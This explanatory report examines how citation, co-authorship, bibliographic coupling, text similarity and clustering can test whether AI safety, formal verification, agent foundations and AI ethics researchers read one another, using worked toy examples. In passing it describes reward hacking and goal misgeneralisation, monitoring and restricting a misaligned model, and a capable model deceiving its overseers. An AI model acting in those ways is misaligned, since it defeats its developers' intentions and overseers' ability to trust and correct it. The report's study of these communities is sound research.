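# Citation and co-authorship networks as evidence of division between AI alignment research communities

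## The four research communities and the claim that they do not read one another

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend or value. Researchers in computer science, mathematics, philosophy and the social sciences work on it or on related problems, and observers often remark that they work in separate camps that ignore one another's papers. Researchers can check this claim using bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, by recording who cites whom and who writes papers with whom, and looking for gaps.

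The four communities are machine learning safety, formal verification, agent foundations and AI ethics. This report uses "community" to mean a group of researchers who share problems, venues and vocabulary. In any particular study, it means whatever set of papers or authors the analysts labelled as a community, which may be quite different.

### Machine learning safety

Engineers train a modern AI system against a measurable target rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the target may poorly represent what they wanted. Machine learning safety is the study of the resulting failures and how to prevent them, especially as systems grow more capable.

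*AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes a typical finding. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. When they moved the coin for testing, the program often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. It could still play the game well but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. A related failure, reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on the chosen measure but badly by the standards of the people who chose it.

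Company laboratories do much of this work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a good example of their thinking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means systems that would match people across most intellectual tasks.) It proposes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. One is to train and supervise the model so that it is aligned. The other is to monitor it and restrict its access, so that it can do little harm if the training fails.

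Safety researchers publish at the large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and often as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that there is no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for safety research. To assemble a set of safety papers, they had to add work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection. The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the technical workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents, double its author's estimate for 2022.

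Researchers disagree about how far the community extends. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their concern that a superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a much more ordinary engineering concern. The two studies describe different sets of papers, and each describes its own set fairly.

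### Formal verification

Formal verification is older than the current concern with AI. Its practitioners write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, then prove that the program meets it for every permitted input.

A toy case shows how proof differs from testing. Suppose a network has a single unit that computes f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), and the specification requires the output never to exceed 1 when x is between 0 and 1. A tester could try a thousand values of x and find no violation, but the values in between would remain unchecked. A proof covers them all because 2x − 1 is at most 1 on that interval, so the larger of 2x − 1 and 0 is also at most 1. This gets harder as networks grow. Each unit of this type has two regimes, flat and sloping, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to check one at a time when n is a few hundred.

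In 2017, at Computer Aided Verification, one of the field's main conferences, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, an algorithm that avoids most of this splitting into cases. They used it to prove properties of prototype neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Verification researchers work largely in university computer science departments and in the chip and software companies that have a use for such proofs.

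A proof guarantees only what its specification states. "The output never exceeds 1" is easy to specify, but nobody knows how to write "the system does not deceive its user" as a formula, which for now limits what the community's methods can offer the others. Some of its members want to change that. SIGPLAN's *PAgE 2026 Call for Papers* (2026), from the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, invited work on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, and described the formal foundations for making them safe as underdeveloped. Formal methods have also reached safety researchers. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a safety meeting, the physicist Max Tegmark presented "vericoding", the automatic writing of programs together with proofs that they are correct.

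### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent considers its possible actions, works out what each would lead to, and takes the best. The theory treats the agent as standing outside the world it acts on, like a player in front of a screen. The field's central problem, described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), arises when the agent is part of its world. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It is made of parts that can change. It can also reason about itself, which makes the standard method of choosing actions fail.

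Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To compare the options, it needs the probability of a good outcome (B) given that it takes the five (A), which is normally calculated as P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). But because the agent is certain that it won't take the five, the formula gives 0/0, and the agent cannot evaluate that option. Demski and Garrabrant also show that some agents which decide by searching for proofs will reliably take the five dollars. These agents can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, but the proof is valid only because it leads them not to take the ten.

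The best-known result in this area is probably the one in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues. It concerns uncertainty about facts that pure thought could settle, such as whether some far-off digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, since it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every logical consequence as of the premises. The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. A reasoner is considered good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits against those prices while risking only a limited sum. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard, but calls the result "theoretically interesting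 but ultimately impractical" because the algorithm wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

All five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. Much of the community's writing since then has appeared on internet forums. Posts under LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* tag run from 2018 into 2026 and include long technical essays, sections of proofs, fellowship notices and a few links to preprints. The community is small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications to a five-day conference of about 35 people, and ILIAD's *Announcing ILIADIII* advertised a broader meeting of a little over 100 people on mathematical approaches to alignment.

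Agent foundations also has unusual standards of evidence. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) wrote that "it's hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to the work. One reader replied that a mathematical framework needs experiments to connect it to anything real, and that present-day AI models are cheap to experiment on. Another pointed to Turing machines and information theory as concepts that came from thought alone. A researcher who sees no use for experiments has little reason to cite experimental papers, which matters when interpreting any citation count.

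### AI ethics

AI ethics studies the harms that AI systems already in use do to people, and how those harms affect some groups more than others. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to look at the institution that bought the system, the history recorded in its training data, and who gets to object.

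The standard example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A program can therefore score respectably on average and still fail badly for one group.

This community has its own venues, which make it by far the easiest of the four to delimit. The two main ones are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Both began in 2018, and by July 2025 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had collected 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES. The authors come from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Most work at universities, and some work at companies or independent organizations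 such as the Distributed AI Research Institute.

### Competing meanings of "alignment"

A literature search for the word "alignment" would gather papers with different and sometimes opposed aims. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals by what has to be aligned, and with what.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what |
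|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in their actual social setting | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that do not lead to a seizure of control |

The phrase "AI alignment" spread from around 2016 in work on takeover avoidance, and other researchers later adopted it for their own purposes. Jha and colleagues identify AI ethics with social judiciousness and AI safety with takeover avoidance. Agent foundations also belongs with takeover avoidance. Formal verification is closest to task reliability, since a specification states a developer's intention exactly. These matches are loose, because many safety papers are about making today's chatbots follow instructions, and ethics researchers often don't use the word "alignment"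 at all.

The ideals can conflict. Work that stops language models from confidently stating falsehoods, for example, serves the first two ideals because it makes the model more reliable and reduces misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that a model that understands the facts better, including facts about its own situation, is better able to deceive its overseers. One could reply that such conflicts are rare and most good work serves everyone. Jha and colleagues partly agree. They grant that filtering training data, for instance, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of the abilities that matter for task reliability. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open how often a gain for one ideal is in practice a loss for another. Even so, two groups that both write "alignment" in their abstracts may have less reason to cite each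 other than the shared word suggests.

### Papers and authors as a network

A network consists of nodes and links. In studies of research communities, the nodes are papers or authors, and a link is any recorded tie between two of them, such as a citation or a co-authored paper. Here are five invented papers.

| Paper | Subject | Community | Authors | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward hacking in a game | Safety | Ana, Ben | – |
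| B | How to detect reward hacking | Safety | Ben, Chen | A |
| C | Bias in hiring software | Ethics | Dara, Eli | – |
| D | Remedies for rejected applicants | Ethics | Eli | C |
| E | How to audit hiring software | Ethics | Chen, Dara | B, C, D |

The network has papers as nodes and citations as links. Its five links are B–A, D–C, E–B, E–C and E–D. All but E–B join papers from the same community, so homophily, the share of links within a community, is 80 per cent.

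The same five papers also give a network of authors, in which two people are linked if they have written a paper together. Ana is linked to Ben, Ben to Chen, Chen to Dara, and Dara to Eli. Every route from the safety authors to the ethics authors runs through the link between Chen and Dara. This makes them bridge authors, people who lie on many of the shortest paths between two communities. Without paper E, the network would split into two pieces.

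In the invented example, Chen co-wrote both B and E, so the only citation between the communities is an author citing their own earlier work. A reader who saw only the network of papers would take that citation for a sign that ethics researchers read safety papers.

### Three claims in one

"They do not read one another" usually stands for three claims, and people who make the remark tend to move between them without notice.

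The plainest version of the claim is that members of different communities seldom cite one another or write papers together. Researchers can check this by counting, once they have decided which papers to include and which community each belongs to. But the two measures are easily confused. Roytburg and Miller counted jointly written papers and deliberately left out citations, but Jha and colleagues cited the result as a finding about "citation patterns". Researchers can cite each other for years without writing a paper together, so evidence for one kind of separation is weak evidence for the other. Neither citations nor co-authorship directly records what anyone has read.

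A stronger claim is that the separation goes beyond ordinary specialisation, such as speech recognition researchers mostly citing other work on speech recognition. Supporting this claim requires an estimate of how many links two groups of this size, age and level of activity would have if nothing in particular kept them apart. Size matters because agent foundations researchers, whose conferences draw a few dozen people, could read everything the other three communities produce and still account for a tiny fraction of the citations those communities receive. In what follows, isolation means having fewer links than estimated, and fragmentation means isolation between communities whose problems overlap enough that each could use the other's work. Showing fragmentation therefore takes evidence about the content of the papers as well as the links between them. Roytburg and Miller suggest some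 places to look for overlap: ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models, and work on accountability has a similar counterpart in work on supervising systems too complex for a person to check unaided.

The subject is of practical interest because of the claim that isolation does damage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe two ways it could. Researchers in one field may rediscover concepts and tools that another field already has, without citing it, or a question that lies between two fields may get attention from neither. They present these as possible effects of separation, and a network cannot show that either has happened. Evidence of duplicated work would be pairs of papers that contain the same result, with no sign that the later authors knew of the earlier work. We would also need to know how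 often this happens *within* a community, since machine learning moves so fast that people repeat the work of close colleagues. To show that a question is neglected, we would need a stated standard for how much work it deserves, and a reason to blame isolation for the shortfall when the question may simply be hard or unfunded.

Separation may also do some good. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for more joint work on shared problems, but allow that merging the communities could be a mistake, because a forced synthesis would dilute the independent lines of inquiry that separate groups can follow. Jha and colleagues go further: they consider proposals to unify safety and ethics research premature, and recommend that conferences set up separate reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment work.

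## What a citation or a jointly written paper shows about reading

Publication databases hold reference lists, author names and usually abstracts. Anyone who wants to know whether two communities read each other has to infer it from these. The usual measures are four kinds of link and one comparison of texts, and they can give quite different results for the same papers.

### Kinds of link

A direct citation, in which one paper lists another among its references, is the simplest link. It is evidence that the later paper's authors knew the earlier paper existed. It also has a direction, which matters when one community may be reading the other's work without being read in return.

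Two papers have a co-citation link if a later paper cites both. The link is evidence that the later paper's authors saw a connection between the two, but not evidence about whether the two papers' authors knew of each other. Co-citation analysis also leaves out papers too new for anyone to have cited, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out.

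Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) treats a large number of shared references as a sign of similar intellectual foundations. Unlike co-citation, coupling works for very recent papers and depends on the authors' own choices of what to cite, and *Complex Systems Science* (2012) gives both as reasons for preferring it. However, two papers can share references even if their authors have never met.

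All three measures come from a single table. Write A(i, k) = 1 if paper i cites paper k, and 0 otherwise. Then for papers i and j:

- co-citation = the sum over all papers k of A(k, i) × A(k, j), which is the number of papers that cite both;
- coupling = the sum over all k of A(i, k) × A(j, k), which is the number of references they share.

The measures produce very different numbers of links. In *StatCite*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied them to 189,101 articles from 62 journals in statistics and related fields, and got about 1.0 million direct citations, 4.4 million co-citation links and 42.2 million coupling links. That works out to links with about 640 other papers for the average paper in the coupling network, compared with 13 in the direct citation network. A single coupling link is therefore very weak evidence of anything, and analysts often weight the links. For example,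 *Complex Systems Science* divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two reference lists' lengths, which gives a weight from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

A co-authorship link joins two people who wrote a paper together or, in some studies, two papers that share an author. It is evidence of collaboration, and often of a shared employer, supervisor or grant.

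Text similarity is calculated from the wording of papers, whereas citation and co-authorship are recorded ties. A language model converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Analysts treat two lists as arrows u and v and compute the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. A high value is evidence that two papers discuss similar subjects in similar language, though their authors may never have heard of each other. Two communities that use different words for the same problem could get a low value, even though these are the communities one would most expect to repeat each other's work by accident.

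Yan and Ding, in *Scholarly network similarities*, compared six types of network and found that co-authorship networks and topic-based networks resembled each other least. They suggest that one of the main differences among the six is between social and cognitive networks. On this evidence, co-authorship is a poor guide to whether researchers work on the same topics.

### Six papers and several answers

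Here are six invented papers about understanding how AI models reach their outputs. Papers F and J came out first, then G and K, then H and L. X, Y and Z are older works that belong to neither community.

| Paper | Community | Subject | Authors | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Safety | Which parts of a network detect faces | Femi, Greta | X, Y |
| G | Safety | Switching those parts off | Greta, Hugo | F, X, Z |
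| H | Safety | Finding parts that pursue a hidden goal | Femi, Hugo | F, G, Y |
| J | Ethics | Explaining a refused loan | Jia, Karim | X, Y |
| K | Ethics | Whether applicants understand explanations | Karim, Lena | J, F, X |
| L | Ethics | Auditing a lender's explanations | Jia, Lena | K, G, Z |

Co-authorship shows a complete split. There are six pairs of co-authors, all of them within a community, so homophily is 100 per cent.

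Bibliographic coupling shows a lot of overlap. Eight of the nine pairs that combine a safety paper with an ethics paper share at least one reference (F and L do not), compared with four of the six pairs within a community. F and J have identical reference lists, so they score the maximum of 1 on the weighted measure, although neither cites the other.

Five of the seven direct citations among the six papers stay within a community. In the other two, an ethics paper cites a safety paper: K cites F, and L cites G. No safety paper cites an ethics paper, although G and H appeared late enough to cite J. So the ethics authors know of the safety work, but there is no sign that the safety authors know of the ethics work.

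Co-citation links F with G, F with J, and G with K. Two of those three links cross the divide, but both come from citations in K and L, which are ethics papers, so they are weaker evidence of integration than they seem. H and L themselves are missing from this network because nobody has cited them yet.

Counting co-authors here would show two entirely separate camps, while counting shared references would show something close to a single field, and both results would be correct. Only direct citation shows that the attention is lopsided, and even then the analysis can easily hide it. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, for instance, add the citations in the two directions together, which is sensible for sorting papers by topic but here would make one-way attention look mutual. Leaving out some references can also change the result. Deng and colleagues build their networks only from references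 to papers inside their own collection. Doing that here would remove X, Y and Z, reduce the coupled pairs across the divide from eight to three, and make F and J appear to have nothing in common.

### Papers that people cite without reading

Direct citation looks like the best of these measures for questions about reading, but people do cite papers they haven't read. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* uses misprints to estimate how often this happens. It examines a famous physics paper with 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them occurred 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same slip in a page number independently, so the repeats probably come from people who copied the reference from someone else's list. If everyone who made an original misprint had read the paper, 45 of these 196 citers, or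 23 per cent, would have read it. Some people will have made a new mistake while copying, which lowers the figure slightly, and the published estimate is that about 20 per cent of citers read the original.

Simkin and Roychowdhury count as a "reader" anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database when compiling the reference list, so they are measuring where people got the reference. Someone could read a paper carefully and still copy its details from elsewhere. They argue that this was rare before the internet, when copying a reference from another paper took as much effort as copying it from the original. Other researchers disputed this, and other misprint studies gave very different answers. *Theory of citing* (2011) reports estimates of copying from 23 per cent to six papers out of seven.

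The argument from effort certainly fails now. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers and found that 73 per cent mostly get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. They also checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight machine learning and security conferences, and found 16 papers that cited the same work under the same wrong title. The likely source was the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website where several of these conferences host their papers. An author who had read the paper there could have copied the error by clicking the button.

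Asking people directly gives a more favourable picture. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about particular papers they had cited. The median answer to "How well do you know this paper?" was 3 out of 5, which meant familiarity with all the findings, the data and methods, and some of the limitations. This probably overstates how well people know the papers they cite, because only about 15 per cent of those contacted finished the survey, people are reluctant to admit citing something they haven't read, and even the lowest answer on the scale implied knowing the main findings. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of the 75 people who used AI tools admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them.

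Authors can also know a paper without using it. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the references had little or no influence on the research. Authors had come across about 42 per cent of them only after the early stages of the project, often by searching a database for support for a point they had already decided to make. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) report that studies of citing habits have classed up to half of citations as perfunctory and up to 40 per cent as persuasive, meaning that the authors wanted to strengthen their position rather than acknowledge an influence.

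Citations between communities may be especially shallow. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) matched about 13 million sentences that report a finding with the closest sentence in the cited paper, and used a trained model to score how well the two agreed. Authors reported findings from their own field more faithfully than findings from other fields. They were also slightly less faithful, by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, when they cited an intermediary paper that had already described the same finding. Both results fit the idea that people often learn about distant work second-hand. However, the fields in this study are whole disciplines, so safety and ethics papers from computer science departments might well count as one field.

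Language models readily invent references to works that don't exist, which nobody can have read. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found such references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports at least 53 affected papers at NeurIPS 2025. They probably have little effect so far on counts of links between communities. Xu and colleagues confirmed about 740 invalid references among their 2.2 million, roughly 3 in 10,000, though they consider that a lower bound. A reference to an imaginary paper can't add a direct citation between two real ones. It can add a coupling link if two real papers list the same imaginary work, and Xu and colleagues did find invalid references that several papers shared. Citations of real papers that an AI suggested and nobody opened are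 a bigger problem, because the links they create look normal.

### Papers that people read and do not cite

The claim that communities do not read one another depends on inferring that researchers haven't read the papers they don't cite. There is much less evidence for this than for the inference that they have read the papers they do cite. Bornmann and Leibel include papers that an author should have cited but didn't in their account of citation errors, but they illustrate it with invented data. There seem to be no solid figures on how often researchers read a paper and don't cite it.

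Reading work without citing it must be very common, because most of what a researcher reads turns out not to bear on the paper they are writing. Someone in agent foundations could follow every new result on language models and have no reason to cite one in a proof about idealised reasoners. Researchers also discuss one another's work in talks, forum posts and private messages, which a database of conference papers doesn't cover.

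One missing citation is only weak evidence that a researcher hasn't read a paper. Suppose half the members of a community have read a certain paper, one in ten of those readers has a reason to cite it in their next paper, and nobody cites it without reading it. Out of 1,000 members, 500 have read the paper and 50 cite it. Of the 950 who don't cite it, 450 have read it, or 47 per cent, so learning that a researcher didn't cite the paper barely lowers our estimate from 50 per cent. With more citation data we could estimate the citation rate more precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether it is low because few people read the paper or because few readers had a reason to cite it.

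A missing citation does seem to mean ignorance in one case, when the uncited work is a published criticism. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) reports that critical letters in journals get only a fraction of the citations of the papers they criticise, and that researchers who cite both tend to work on the topics closest to the original. The study's explanation is that most people don't know about the letters, and those who do usually cite them. That seems plausible, since anyone who relies on a result has an obvious reason to mention a published attack on it. In AI research, then, a missing citation is most informative when two papers address the same question so closely that someone writing one would have felt obliged to mention the other if they had read it. Finding such pairs requires looking at the papers' content, because citation counts alone cannot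 identify them.

### Citations that dismiss

A citation can also come from an author who read the other community's work and thought it was worthless, and the link looks the same in the data. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies of why and how authors cite, and the share of critical citations in them varies widely. In one study of papers citing a work on management, 3.4 per cent of the citing passages were critical, while the figure was 30 per cent in a study of 40 engineering papers. Some of that gap probably comes from how the studies defined a critical citation, since engineers routinely point out a flaw in an earlier method before presenting their own.

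A hostile citation is good evidence of reading, possibly better than a polite one, because attacking a paper in detail requires knowing something about it. It is bad evidence of cooperation or shared aims. If half the citations from ethics papers to safety papers described the safety work as a distraction, a rising count would show growing attention and perhaps growing hostility. Distinguishing hostile citations from friendly ones requires reading the sentences around them, which some researchers have done for safety and ethics papers.

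### The case for co-authorship, and the objection

Two teams that mapped parts of the field counted co-authors instead of citations. Roytburg and Miller argue that co-authorship shows collaboration, and full engagement with a co-author's research agenda, more directly than any other link. They also note that AI researchers collaborate so much that the resulting network is dense. They consider citations noisy and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work, and say that separation is harder to study with citations because they have a direction.

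The other team, social science doctoral students at Columbia University who mapped co-authorship in AI safety, had more practical reasons for not using citations. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and the team could not find a convincing way to correct for this in a field that moves quickly and publishes much of its work as posts and preprints. They also thought a citation was much more ambiguous than a public decision to write a paper together, and they were more interested in collaboration than in influence.

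That last reason justifies using co-authorship for Roytburg and Miller's project, but the case for using it to study whether communities exchange ideas is much weaker. They support their complaint that citations are noisy by citing a review by Tahamtan and Bornmann. The review does show that people cite for many reasons, but its remedy is to look at the text around each citation, not to abandon citations. The direction of citations was the most informative part of the data in the invented example, and it is a nuisance only if one wants a single number for the distance between two groups.

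Co-authorship data is noisy too. Deng and colleagues didn't build a co-authorship network because they would first have had to work out which authors with the same name were the same person, and which different names belonged to one person. Mistakes in this step can badly distort a study of separation. If a database merges two researchers called Wei Zhang, one in each community, the network will show a single author connecting the communities when no such person exists.

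The main objection is that researchers read many more people than they write with. Writing a paper with someone takes months and usually requires knowing them, while reading their paper takes an afternoon. A researcher may have twenty co-authors and read hundreds of people, so we would expect most pairs of researchers to have no joint papers, including those who follow each other's work closely. Roytburg and Miller rightly accept this in their limitations, where they say their findings measure social and institutional separation and not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange. But elsewhere in the paper they treat the fragility of the co-authorship network as showing that the "intellectual exchange" between the communities is fragile, which goes beyond what they measured.

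### Which measure answers which question

| Question about two communities | Measure to use | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do their members work together? | Co-authorship | Confused identities; most people who read each other never collaborate |
| Does each know of the other's work? | Direct citation, counted separately in each direction | Some citers have not read the paper, and many readers have no reason to cite it |
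| Do they draw on the same earlier work? | Bibliographic coupling | Popular textbooks and methods link strangers |
| Do later authors connect their work? | Co-citation | New papers are missing, and one community may supply all the links |
| Do they write about similar subjects? | Text similarity | Different vocabularies can hide a shared problem |
| What do they make of each other's work? | The text around each citation | Slow, and coders may disagree |

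The table has no row for whether safety and ethics researchers read each other's work, because none of these measures shows that directly. Counts of direct citations in both directions come closest, especially between papers similar enough that a reader would have had a reason to cite. A better test would adapt the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues to ask safety researchers which ethics papers they know from a list close to their own topics, and ask ethics researchers the same about safety papers. Including a few invented titles would show how many people claim to know papers that don't exist.

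## How the choice and labelling of papers shapes the result

Estimates of the number of AI safety papers differ by a factor of more than ten. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 that they classed as purely about safety, all from twelve conferences. *The state of global AI safety research*, a summary of older data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 alone. The counts are compatible because each project had its own rule for what to include. The rule also determines which links an analyst can find. A choice that loses links between communities, or adds links within them, makes them look more isolated than they are, and a choice that does the reverse makes them look less isolated.

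### Six ways to draw a boundary

The simplest rule is to take everything published at certain venues, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did for ethics with FAccT and AIES. Anyone can repeat this, and nobody has to judge individual papers. But a safety researcher who publishes at FAccT then counts as an ethics author, and their ordinary citations of safety colleagues look like links between the communities, which makes the communities look less isolated than they are. The rule also misses fairness papers at NeurIPS and ICML. Fairness researchers who publish there meet machine learning researchers every year and probably know more safety work than most FAccT authors do, so leaving out their papers exaggerates isolation.

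Keyword searches find papers wherever they appeared. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote queries for Scopus, a commercial database, and adjusted them until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. This check didn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. They also dropped topics that couldn't reach 90 per cent, including "verifiability", so much of the research on formal verification is missing. The queries also brought in a lot of applied engineering. The most common journal for technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems" appeared as a keyword 929 times. I doubt many alignment researchers would recognise this as their literature. Researchers whose work shares only a keyword rarely cite each other, so a corpus like this makes a community look loosely connected, and its separation from other communities looks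 less remarkable than it is.

A trained classifier can catch papers that lack the expected words. People label a sample of papers as in or out, and a program learns to sort the rest from their wording. The results therefore reflect the labellers' idea of the field. The prominent clusters of safety research in ETO's data include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which most people would call ethics. Juric and colleagues likewise made ethics a branch of safety. When ethics is counted as part of safety, a comparison of safety with other fields won't show any gap between safety and ethics.

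Selecting papers by organisation, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did for part of their safety collection, picks up preprints that selecting by venue would miss. However, colleagues write together and cite each other more than strangers do, so this method favours links within the community and exaggerates its isolation. Roytburg and Miller say they left out preprints because they would have had to find them by following network ties, which would distort a study of those ties. The same objection applies to "snowballing", where analysts add papers by following the citations of papers they already have.

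Experts can also pick a canon by hand, usually to support another method. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords against a canon of 75 safety papers and 75 ethics papers, drawn from surveys of the two fields. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, limited their map of AI bias research to work from 2015 onwards but also included one paper from 2012 because of its impact. It is the third most cited of the 692 papers in their map. Famous works attract citations from all communities, which hides isolation among the ordinary papers. A canon drawn from one community's surveys probably exaggerates division by leaving out work that sits between communities.

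The sixth way is clustering, in which a program draws the boundary from the links or the texts themselves. Analysts often combine it with the other rules. Research on charities and philanthropy, a field unrelated to AI, shows unusually clearly how much the rules matter. In *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies*, Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier studies. One examined the field's own journals and found the field becoming more cohesive. The other added a keyword search and found that many papers using the field's vocabulary barely cite its core journals. Ai and colleagues combined 19 journals with 169 keywords, which gave them 60,917 articles. About 30 per cent had no link to the rest and were left out of the clustering, which found three weakly connected centres among the others. Leaving out unlinked papers is normal practice, but it hides isolation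 because those papers are the most isolated.

### How clustering works

Most clustering of citation networks tries to maximise a quantity called modularity, usually written Q:

Q = the sum over all groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside the group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's papers (every link has two ends). The first term is the share of links inside the group. The second is the share expected if every paper kept its number of links but were linked to other papers at random.

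Of the six invented papers on explaining AI models, F, G and H are in the safety group and J, K and L are in the ethics group. They have seven citations among them, so m = 7 if we ignore direction. The safety group has 3 internal links and 8 link ends, and the ethics group has 2 internal links and 6 link ends. So Q = 3/7 − (8/14)² + 2/7 − (6/14)², or about 0.20. Moving L into the safety group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six papers in one group lowers it to 0. A program that maximised Q would recover the original labels.

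Nobody can check every possible grouping of 40,000 papers, so programs search for a good one. Ai and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, which works like this:

1. Put every paper in a group of its own.
2. Move papers one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most, until no move helps.
3. Reopen each group and rebuild it from single papers, joining only those that are well connected. A group made of two loosely attached pieces can come apart here.
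4. Treat each piece as a single node, start from the groups found in step 2, and go back to moving nodes. Stop when nothing changes.

The third step improves on the older Louvain method, which could produce a group whose parts had no links to each other. The search is partly random, so two runs on the same data can give different results.

Modularity can also miss small groups, a problem known as the resolution limit. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the number of links between them exceeds d₁d₂/2m. Suppose two groups have 50 links inside each and a single link between them, so each has 101 link ends. In a network of 1,000 links, the threshold is 10,201/2,000, or about 5, and the groups stay separate. If the analyst adds unrelated papers until the network has 10,000 links, the threshold falls to about 0.5 and the program merges the groups, though neither has changed. A community as small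 as agent foundations could be merged into machine learning safety this way, which would hide its isolation. Analysts can multiply the second term of Q by a "resolution" setting to get smaller groups, but too high a setting splits real communities along lines their members wouldn't recognise.

A more basic problem is that using clusters to measure isolation exaggerates it, because the program looks for groups with few links between them. Even a random network can be divided into groups that give a positive Q. The obvious remedy is to form the groups from one kind of data, such as text, and count the links between them in another, such as citations.

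### How settings move the boundary

Text clusters also depend on settings. Shrestha and colleagues manually sorted their 692 papers on AI bias into five domains: general fairness, language models, health, recommender systems and graph-based methods. Separately, they converted each abstract into an embedding, used the program UMAP to plot the embeddings as points on a flat map, and used another program, HDBSCAN, to look for dense patches of points.

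They compared the patches with the hand-assigned domains using the adjusted Rand index, which works on pairs of papers. Let N be the number of possible pairs, A the number that one sorting puts together, B the number that the other puts together, and S the number that both put together. By chance alone, S would be about E = AB/N. The index is

(S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

which is 1 for identical sortings and around 0 for a match no better than chance. For the six invented papers, suppose a program puts L with the safety papers by mistake. Then N = 15, A = 6, B = 7 and S = 4, which gives E = 2.8 and an index of 0.32. The two sortings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but much of that agreement would have happened anyway.

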